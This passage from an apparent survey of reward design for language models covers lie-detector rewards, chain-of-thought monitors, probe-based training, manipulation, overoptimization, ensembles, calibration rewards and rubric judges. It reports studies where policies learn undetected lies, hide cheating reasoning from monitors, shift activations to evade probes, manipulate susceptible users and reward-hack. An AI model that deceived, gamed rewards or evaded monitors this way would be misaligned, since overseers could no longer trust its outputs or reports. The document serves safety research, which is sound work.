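This is less than the reward of 1 for the truth whenever t is above one third. Honesty should therefore have received a higher reward in all three cases, yet the second policy lied almost every time. The calculation assumes that every lie is equally likely to escape detection. If a detector catches 57% of lies overall but only 10% of a certain kind, lies of that kind receive an average reward of 1.7, and a policy that discovers them gets more reward by lying than by telling the truth.

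GRPO generally produced deception rates above 85% when the detector caught fewer than roughly 70–75% of lies. DPO kept deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model lied on 22% of the test prompts, though, so a DPO rate near 25% would be no improvement.

Three factors decided whether training produced an honest policy:

- The detector's accuracy mattered most clearly with GRPO. Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%.
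- Less exploration favoured honesty. A policy trained with DPO cannot try out answers and learn which ones pass.
- A strong KL penalty kept the policy close to an honest reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, around 90% of answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. With a detector that caught about 90%, β made much less difference.

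The last two safeguards probably have a safety tax, because they also limit what else the policy can learn. Cundy and Gleave note that algorithms like GRPO usually outperform DPO, and that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties. A better detector doesn't limit the policy's learning in this way. DolusChat doesn't measure how well an answer does its task, so the experiment cannot show how large the safety tax is or whether there was any capability spillover.

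It is also unclear how the results would change with larger models. Detectors work better on larger ones, with an AUROC of 0.981 at 1 billion parameters and 0.995 at 70 billion. But with a more powerful reward model, GRPO needed a higher detection rate to produce an honest policy, apparently because that reward model was better at predicting which lies would go undetected.

Companies may use the method anyway, because it saves money. Suppose 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a detector trained on 300 lies catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of honest answers. Finding the training examples and checking every flagged answer takes 18,000 expensive labels. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of lies, so the average reward for a lie would be 1.55, higher than the reward for the truth. (The paper prints 1.475.) With the detector, the average reward for a lie is −0.4, as long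 as the policy doesn't learn to evade detection.

### Penalising suspicious reasoning

Detectors that read a model's chain of thought face the same problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a language model to read another model's reasoning during training and penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. The reasoning stopped triggering the monitor, but the model could still cheat.

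Korbak, Carroll and Baker note that OpenAI has since committed to not applying optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. Such a commitment is easy to break by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

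*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* helps explain when penalties fail. The researchers trained a small model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and penalised it whenever a probe or an LLM judge flagged its output. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat. Its programming skill ended slightly above its starting level with the judge and slightly below it with the probe. Both results were far below that of a model trained on a version of the task with no way to cheat.

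The team then simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as the real monitors or better, although the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Random errors contain no pattern for the policy to learn, so honesty stays the better choice. A real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, as Cundy and Gleave's detector did, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

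A detector's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reward. A funder should ask how often a policy misbehaves after being trained with the detector as its reward, as judged by people or by a different detector not used in training.

The same experiments show that work on reward hacking can also improve capabilities when the baseline policy cheats. More accurate simulated monitors led to both less cheating and better programming.

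### Training on a model's internal states

A policy trained on a probe can change its activations so that the probe no longer works, without behaving any better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares fixed probes with probes updated after every training step. With fixed probes for harmfulness, the training loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with many harmful requests. Continuously updated probes made the models less harmful.

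The method also improved honesty. Qwen3-14B scored 0.47 on 100 prompts from MASK before training and between 0.63 and 0.75 afterwards, depending on the type of probe. The gain is larger than the 9 to 12 points that a simple instruction to be honest added for the Llama 2 models. The researchers chose the best version of each trained model partly by its score on these prompts, so the true gain may be somewhat smaller. Average performance on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following stayed close to the original level, so the honesty gain did not come from greater general ability. New probes still detected dishonesty in the trained models, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99.

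The results for harmful requests were less useful in practice. The models almost never refused outright. They often reinterpreted the request as something harmless, and many of their answers were garbled. A probe penalises the unwanted property without specifying what a good answer looks like, so a developer would still need a reward for helpfulness.

How the probe's score enters training also matters. In reinforcement learning, the score can serve only as a reward, which makes some outputs more likely than others, or the training algorithm can calculate how to change the activations directly to lower the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that both approaches could stop a model from cheating while it continued to solve tasks honestly. Changing the activations directly made the original probe much less reliable,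 but it stayed largely reliable when the score was used only as a reward. In either case, a newly fitted linear probe could usually detect the unwanted behaviour again.

The results also show that a fixed probe can work if it reads a fixed model. On harmful requests, rewards from a probe on a frozen copy of the original model reduced harm more than rewards from continuously updated probes, at the same level of general usefulness. The policy can change its own activations, but it can lower the score from a probe on the frozen copy only by writing something different.

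The evidence on rewards is not entirely consistent. In the programming experiments above, an ordinary penalty was enough to shift the policy's activations away from the probe. When the probe was trained on data from other tasks, the shift came after cheating had become common. When it was trained on earlier runs of the same task, the penalty kept cheating down in new runs, but the activations shifted by a similar amount. A fall in cheating therefore does not prove that the probe still works. An earlier paper, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), found that the algorithm also mattered. With DPO, toxicity remained much easier to detect after training on a probe than after training on a text classifier, but the probe had no such advantage with supervised training. This result may not carry over to lies, because toxic language is easy to see in the output.

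A probe can also target the reasons for a decision. A model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but it should not use gender to set the score. A judge that reads only the text can detect a mention of gender but not whether it changed the score. Fel and colleagues penalised this kind of dependence to reduce sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without changing the preference data. General capabilities held up, which makes this a promising example of a safety gain without obvious spillover.

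### Manipulation

Ordinary training on human approval can encourage a model to mislead people without telling a lie that these probes would detect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people limited time to check answers a model produced before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, so people accepted more wrong ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the most susceptible users and behave well with the rest, which a monitor of average behaviour could easily miss.

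Manipulation is harder to label than lying because labellers can check a lie against what the model represents as true, whereas a manipulative reply may be entirely true. Suppose someone asks about home alarms, and a chatbot correctly replies that burglaries in the area rose last year and that the discount ends tonight. This is ordinary sales talk if the customer is moving house, but it may exploit her fear if she has just written that she has not slept since a break-in.

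*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested this effect using replies in which an assistant pushed a user towards something. The researchers changed only the sentence in which the user disclosed a personal detail, then had two judges label the exchanges again. Of the 4,810 rows in the resulting dataset, 4,226 belonged to replies whose label changed. A detector that reads only the reply cannot label both versions of these exchanges correctly, because the reply is identical in both but the labels are opposite. The judges considered only 14.3% of the altered exchanges natural, compared with 40.0% of the originals, so the proportion of replies whose label depends on the disclosure could be quite different in real conversations.

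Researchers also have to decide what a label should measure. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates whether a reply is manipulative from whether the manipulation is morally wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes a model's tendency to use manipulative tactics from its success in changing what people believe or do. Its experiments had people in the United States, Britain and India talk with a model about public policy, finance and health, and some of their decisions had real stakes. A judge can look for tactics in thousands of transcripts, but measuring success takes an experiment with people, which is far too slow to score every output during training. As with a harm score, someone could also reward success instead of penalizing it, to train a more persuasive model.

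Language models are only moderately good at recognising manipulation, at least in older tests. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, 2025) reports scores between 65.2% and 89.7% for models including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, with consistent weaknesses in recognising replies that undermine a user's autonomy. Current models may well do better. *CogManip* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in conversations of several turns, but GPT-4o is both the simulated user and the judge. The results therefore depend heavily on how one older model responds to persuasion and what it judges objectionable.

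No published work seems to measure how using a manipulation detector as a reward affects general ability. The target is narrow, so a large effect is unlikely, but the safety gain may be narrow too. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six frontier models by how often they manipulated in six settings, from negotiations to office work, using 13,590 scenarios. The average rank correlation between settings was only 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting barely predicted its rank in another. Instructions and incentives had the most influence when models had a reason to misstate what they would do next, whereas task difficulty mattered most when they had a reason to misstate a fact. A reward that reduces manipulation in negotiations therefore needs separate tests in every other setting where the developer plans to use the model.

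## Rewards that account for uncertainty

A policy can learn to exploit the mistakes of any reward model, not just those of a lie detector. Some researchers therefore have the reward model estimate how uncertain each score is, and lower the reward where the score may be wrong. Others use "uncertainty" to mean the policy's confidence in its own answers, and they reward the policy for stating that confidence accurately. Proposals use the term "uncertainty-aware" for both approaches, but their effects differ. Lowering uncertain rewards lets a developer train harder towards any goal, while rewarding calibrated confidence mainly changes how much users can rely on what the policy tells them.

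### Overoptimization

Measuring overoptimization with human raters would take an enormous number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

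The team optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, without any training. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold scores were close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a sets the early gain, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. In an invented best-of-n case with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. Choosing from more answers than that makes the chosen one worse on average. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results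 for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy reward models and more labels gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger policies did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too.

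More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the true gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}},$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises ln M from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundred times as much data increases the attainable gain by only about 22%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model very well, explaining at least 97% of the variation. It also suggests how far to let the policy move, since a K well above ln M risks overoptimization and a smaller one wastes data. Developers cannot simply copy that limit into a reinforcement learning run, however. The experiments used best-of-n and a similar way of reweighting outputs, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning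 uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement.

### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task, often on the same comparisons but from different random starting points. If the data settle which answer is better, the models should agree. If they disagree, the score is partly a guess. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance,

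$$R(x,y) = \bar{r} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(r_i - \bar{r}\right)^2,$$

where k is the number of reward models and r̄ their mean score. Suppose four reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 6, 5, 1, 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.25 |

Answer B's scores differ from their mean by 2, 1, −3 and 0, so the variance is 14/4, or 3.5, and the penalty is 1.75. Training on the mean would favour B, while both cautious rules favour A. The cautious rules choose correctly if B contains an invented fact that only the model scoring it 1 detected, but they reject the better answer if that model was wrong.

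Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero, so a reward model that added 10 to every answer's score would almost never give the lowest score in an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero.

Coste and colleagues used ensembles of five small reward models. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The cautious rules showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization only with a KL penalty, though a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model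 needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final policy.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed much more about the outputs of a policy trained using one of them as the reward, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

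Ensembles drawn from different pretraining runs were the most useful. When the task was summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by such an ensemble higher than the original policy's summary 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. That gain is modest given the expense of pretraining a new language model for every member. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than other ways of combining the members' scores.

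Some reward hacks got past every ensemble because all the members gave them high scores. A policy trained to be helpful began writing lists in about half its answers, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer details to get wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give useful warnings near the examples they learned from, but that their members can all make the same mistake far from those examples, which is where training takes the policy. Gleave and Irving had already found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that they attributed this partly to all the members coming from one language model.

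A more serious problem for safety is that raters may consistently prefer flattery or pleasing lies. Disagreement between reward models can reveal a shortage of data, but not a bias that all the raters share, because every model will learn it. The random label flips in Coste and colleagues' experiments do not test for such a bias.

### Newer ways to be cautious

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can make the low scores more probable but pays a price for doing so. The resulting reward is

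$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. As β grows, the reward approaches the mean, and as β shrinks it approaches the lowest score. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ should be 1/(2β).

For answer B in the table, the formula gives 2.31 when β is 1, close to the 2.25 from subtracting half the variance. When β is 0.1, the formula gives 1.14, just above the lowest score, while the variance rule gives −13.5, far below all four reward models' scores. The variance rule may therefore stop working when a developer changes the KL penalty. Estimating the variance from an ensemble of five also has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues stress that penalizing uncertainty helps only if the estimated uncertainty reflects how wrong the reward model is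 likely to be.

Some recent methods try to improve that estimate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets error bars based on a model's mistakes on held-out examples. Training then gives less weight to uncertain scores. The paper reports less reward hacking and better answers on three preference datasets, including one about safety. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies random network distillation to best-of-n sampling. A small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network on familiar text, and a large prediction error signals that a new answer is unfamiliar. In principle, this could catch an odd answer that every reward model in an ensemble scores highly. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% less reward hacking, but in grid worlds, which are simple toy environments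 without language.

### Training harder on any reward

Most of these language-model experiments measured the general quality of answers, and the ensembles improved it. Coste and colleagues used ordinary instruction-following data, so their results can be used to check for capability spillover without swapping safety labels for general ones. A developer who can safely reduce the KL penalty by a factor of 20 will get more out of the same preference data, whatever behavior is being rewarded. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, describes uses that are closer still to capability research, such as rewarding a model's own confidence so that it can improve itself.

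The safety argument is that a policy trained on a flawed reward may do things nobody wanted, and a capable agent could do much more harm this way than a chatbot that overuses lists. Caution about uncertain rewards reduces this risk if training stays the same. But if developers respond by training until overoptimization reappears, they keep the capability gain and lose much of the safety gain. I therefore expect general work on reward uncertainty to favour capability at least as much as safety.

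Caution about uncertain scores favours safety more clearly when a developer applies it only to harm. Safe RLHF trains a cost model that gives harmful answers positive scores. Suppose three such models score an answer −1, −1 and 2. The mean is 0, which just meets the limit, but a cautious developer would use the highest score, 2, and penalise the answer. The developer could still use the mean for helpfulness. The policy would then lose some useful answers on topics where the harm scores are uncertain, but training would not push it harder towards general ability.

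### Why models guess

Ordinary training teaches a policy to hide its uncertainty. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a main reason models keep inventing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

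More capable models still need to abstain sometimes. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer those missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). With a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9, so a model that is 80% sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 if it answers, and should abstain. At 95% the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer. For a target of 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. They want existing benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few extra hallucination tests will not outweigh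 many popular tests that reward guessing.

### Training a model to abstain

Several teams have used similar scores as rewards. In *TruthRL* (2025), right-or-wrong rewards quickly drove abstention almost to zero, while a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer preserved it. As *TIAR* (2026) points out, the second scheme favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% sure, which is a low threshold for medical advice.

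Ideally, a model would abstain only when it would have been wrong. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) came fairly close to this with Qwen3-8B. On the questions the model chose to answer, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a test of facts about obscure subjects, and from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA. The model had not necessarily learned more, since its accuracy over all the questions fell slightly, by less than 15% of its original level, because it sometimes abstained when it would have been right. The training therefore improved safety with a small safety tax and no visible capability spillover.

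Training can also make a model abstain far too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 led to a rapid rise in abstention and a fall in accuracy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. If a model answers nearly everything and loses points on average, training strengthens a general tendency to abstain, which spreads to questions the model can answer. Once it hardly ever answers, it has few chances to learn that answering can be rewarded. At the same time, the KL penalty pulls it less strongly towards the original policy. The average reward climbs towards zero throughout, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement. In one experiment, models stopped answering questions they could still solve, and this happened within ten training steps.

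Che and colleagues found a further problem in GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a policy produces seven abstentions and one wrong answer with a penalty of 4.5. After the division, the wrong answer counts as −2.65, as it would with a penalty of 1 or 100. A right answer in its place would count as +2.65. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but when answers are this rare, the threshold drops to 50%.

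One proposed approach is to train the model to answer every question and state its confidence. The developer rewards both accuracy and calibration, and hides low-confidence answers only after deployment. In experiments, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. The gain in accuracy is unsurprising, since the training rewards it directly.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

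The best-known method of this kind is RLCR, which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one earns −0.64. The squared error is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950.

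If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \left[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The policy maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which earns p². Misstating its confidence therefore lowers the expected reward, while becoming more accurate raises it. A policy that is right 60% of the time and always claims certainty has an expected reward of 0.20. Perfect calibration would raise that to 0.36 and perfect accuracy to 1, so most of the available gain in this example comes from accuracy.

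Removing the reward for accuracy creates a worse problem. If the reward is only −(q − c)², its maximum is 0, and a policy can get that every time by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods which rewarded calibration alone could be exploited this way. Giving the calibration term too much weight has a similar effect. If the squared error counts double, the best expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. The policy would then earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

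Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both from two-thirds of the examples. They trained another copy on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence, so 0 is perfect.

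| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training produced a calibration error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, the same as a model that claimed certainty on every question and got 63% right. RLCR removed nearly all of that error. Accuracy was 39.7% before training, and the confidence term contributed none of RLCR's large gain over that figure. The comparison with ordinary training shows this, whereas a before-and-after test would have credited the whole gain to RLCR. The two models did not use quite equal compute, since the RLCR model wrote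 249 tokens per answer and the ordinary one wrote 92. When told to skip its written analysis of uncertainty, the RLCR model used 113 tokens and its calibration error was still only 0.09.

RLCR did less well in a later test on a reasoning model. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and measured an average accuracy of 61.0% on mathematics with RLCR, compared with 62.1% for ordinary training. On GPQA, RLCR was 10 points less accurate, a substantial loss of capability. Its calibration error in mathematics was also higher, at 0.189 against 0.130, but that comparison is unfair to RLCR because the ordinary model's confidence came from a probe trained for the purpose, while RLCR's came from the model's own words. Their own method rewards a larger gap in the probe's confidence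 between promising and unpromising stages of reasoning. It reached 61.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.091.

Stated confidence is a limited training signal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a policy learns only from the confidence values it happens to write, so it may never try the right one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models tend to repeat the same few numbers whether their answers are right or wrong.

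### Why the choice of calibration score matters

The Brier score is popular in calibration research, but it also measures accuracy. Ren and colleagues explain this in *Safetywashing* by splitting it into two parts. If P(c) is the share of right answers among those given with confidence c, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(P(c) - c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[P(c)\,(1 - P(c))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}.$$

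The calibration part is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The refinement part is small when the answers at each level of confidence are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. RMS calibration error is the square root of the calibration part alone. Lower is better for all these scores.

| Invented model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration | Refinement | Brier | RMS calibration error |
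|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | Always 90% | 80% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident, yet B has the better Brier score because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in real chat models answering MMLU questions. Accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with calibration as measured by the Brier score, but only 20.1% as measured by RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. A company could therefore improve its Brier score just by training a larger model and report the gain as progress in safety.

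Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error, but Model A gets a perfect score on it even though its confidence doesn't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was also right 60% of the time, but said 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one, would get the same score and be far more useful. Evaluators can detect the difference with AUROC, which measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Model A would get 50% and the more useful model 100%. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised the AUROC from 50% to 69%, so the model's confidence became more informative as well as better calibrated on average.

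### When confidence makes a model more capable

Informative confidence can also improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and gave more weight to the answers it was more confident in, which beat a simple majority vote without an outside reward model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* uses confidence in training, weighting each attempt according to the gap between the model's confidence and the result. Both accuracy and calibration improved in mathematics and code. This direct capability spillover gives even a developer with no interest in safety good reason to use the method.

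To get only the safety gain, developers can leave the policy unchanged and train a separate model to estimate how likely the policy's answers are to be right. Damani and colleagues tried this as a baseline. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.03 for RLCR, and 0.24 on the other datasets, compared with 0.21 for RLCR. The drawback is the extra compute needed to run the second model, which is as large as the policy.

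## General helpfulness judges, rubrics and critics

Developers need general helpfulness judges because most chatbot requests have no answer key. Safety researchers have a similar need because they expect models to produce work that people cannot check without help. Much of the research on general judging therefore serves both groups, and how much it favors safety depends on details such as how a judge weighs its criteria.

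### How general scoring works now

Many newer reward models write out their reasoning before they score an answer, and a program extracts the score from the text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that DeepSeek built from a 27-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, it writes a set of principles, a critique of the answers based on those principles, and a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. During training, it received a reward of 1 when it gave its highest score to the answer marked best in the data, and −1 otherwise.

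The principles differ from run to run, so repeating the process and adding up the scores improves the result. If answer A gets 7, 8 and 6 in three runs and answer B gets 7, 6 and 7, A wins by 21 to 20. On a group of reward-model benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 67.9% with one run to 71.0% with 32 runs, and to 72.8% when a second model discarded the less reliable critiques. A conventional reward model still scored higher on questions with verifiable answers, at 66.7% against 63.2%. All these figures measure the scorer itself, and the team left training policies with it to future work.

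Other developers already train policies this way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a reward model that reasons about how likely an answer is to beat a fixed reference answer. During its training, the developers penalised the reward model for reaching the right verdict through flawed reasoning. They kept rule-based checkers for code and logic, where exact checks exist.

### What a rubric rewards

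A rubric splits quality into criteria that an LLM judge can check separately. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where c is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which an answer should avoid, had a weight of 0.9.

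Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen for a headache while on blood-pressure tablets. An invented rubric with those weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Share of reward | Mainly rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | Essential | 1.0 | 28% | Competence |
| Suggests a suitable alternative | Important | 0.7 | 19% | Competence |
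| Says which symptoms need urgent care | Important | 0.7 | 19% | Both |
| Uses plain language | Optional | 0.3 | 8% | Competence |
| Does not pretend to know which tablets the user takes | Pitfall | 0.9 | 25% | Safety |

Competence alone accounts for 56% of the reward and honesty for 25%. The remaining 19% is for including a warning that protects the user but requires medical knowledge to write.

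Adding up the criterion scores also lets competence make up for dishonesty. An answer that fails the last criterion by falsely claiming to know what the user is taking, but meets all the others, earns 2.7 out of 3.6, or 0.75. An honest answer that explains the risk and lists the urgent symptoms, but offers no alternative and uses jargon, earns 0.72, so training would favour the dishonest answer.

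The safety share of the training signal can be smaller still. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, so a criterion that every output for a prompt meets cancels out. If no output falsely claims knowledge of the tablets, the honesty criterion adds 0.25 to every reward and has no effect on the update. Most of the remaining signal then rewards competence.

Judges also misapply the criteria. In an example from *MetaRubric* (2026), one criterion required the answer to ask where a patient lives. The answer noted only that guidelines vary by region, but the judge marked the criterion as met. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to mention a precaution without taking it.

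Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with scoring rubrics written by physicians. In one comparison, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on other prompts from the set.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge gives one overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
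| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge uses a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Judge uses a rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In these rubric runs, the judge saw all the criteria and gave a single rating. This worked better overall than adding up fixed weights, but we can't tell exactly how much of the reward went to safety. HealthBench has the same problem because it covers both safety and helpfulness, so a higher total could come from either. When the training used science questions instead, GPQA accuracy was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than with a single overall rating. GPQA scores closely follow general ability, so that gain is capability spillover.

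Rubrics are also useful where exact checks exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubric rewards with exact checks has beaten using either alone, and that some teams use rubrics to penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that an answer checker would accept.

### How much a better judge improves the policy

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, directly measured the spillover from a general reward model. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of steps. One copy was trained on mathematics problems with an answer checker, and another on ordinary chat prompts with a general reward model that was never given a correct answer. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems. The last two benchmarks test conversation, and an LLM judge scores them.

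| Training | MATH500 | GPQA | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
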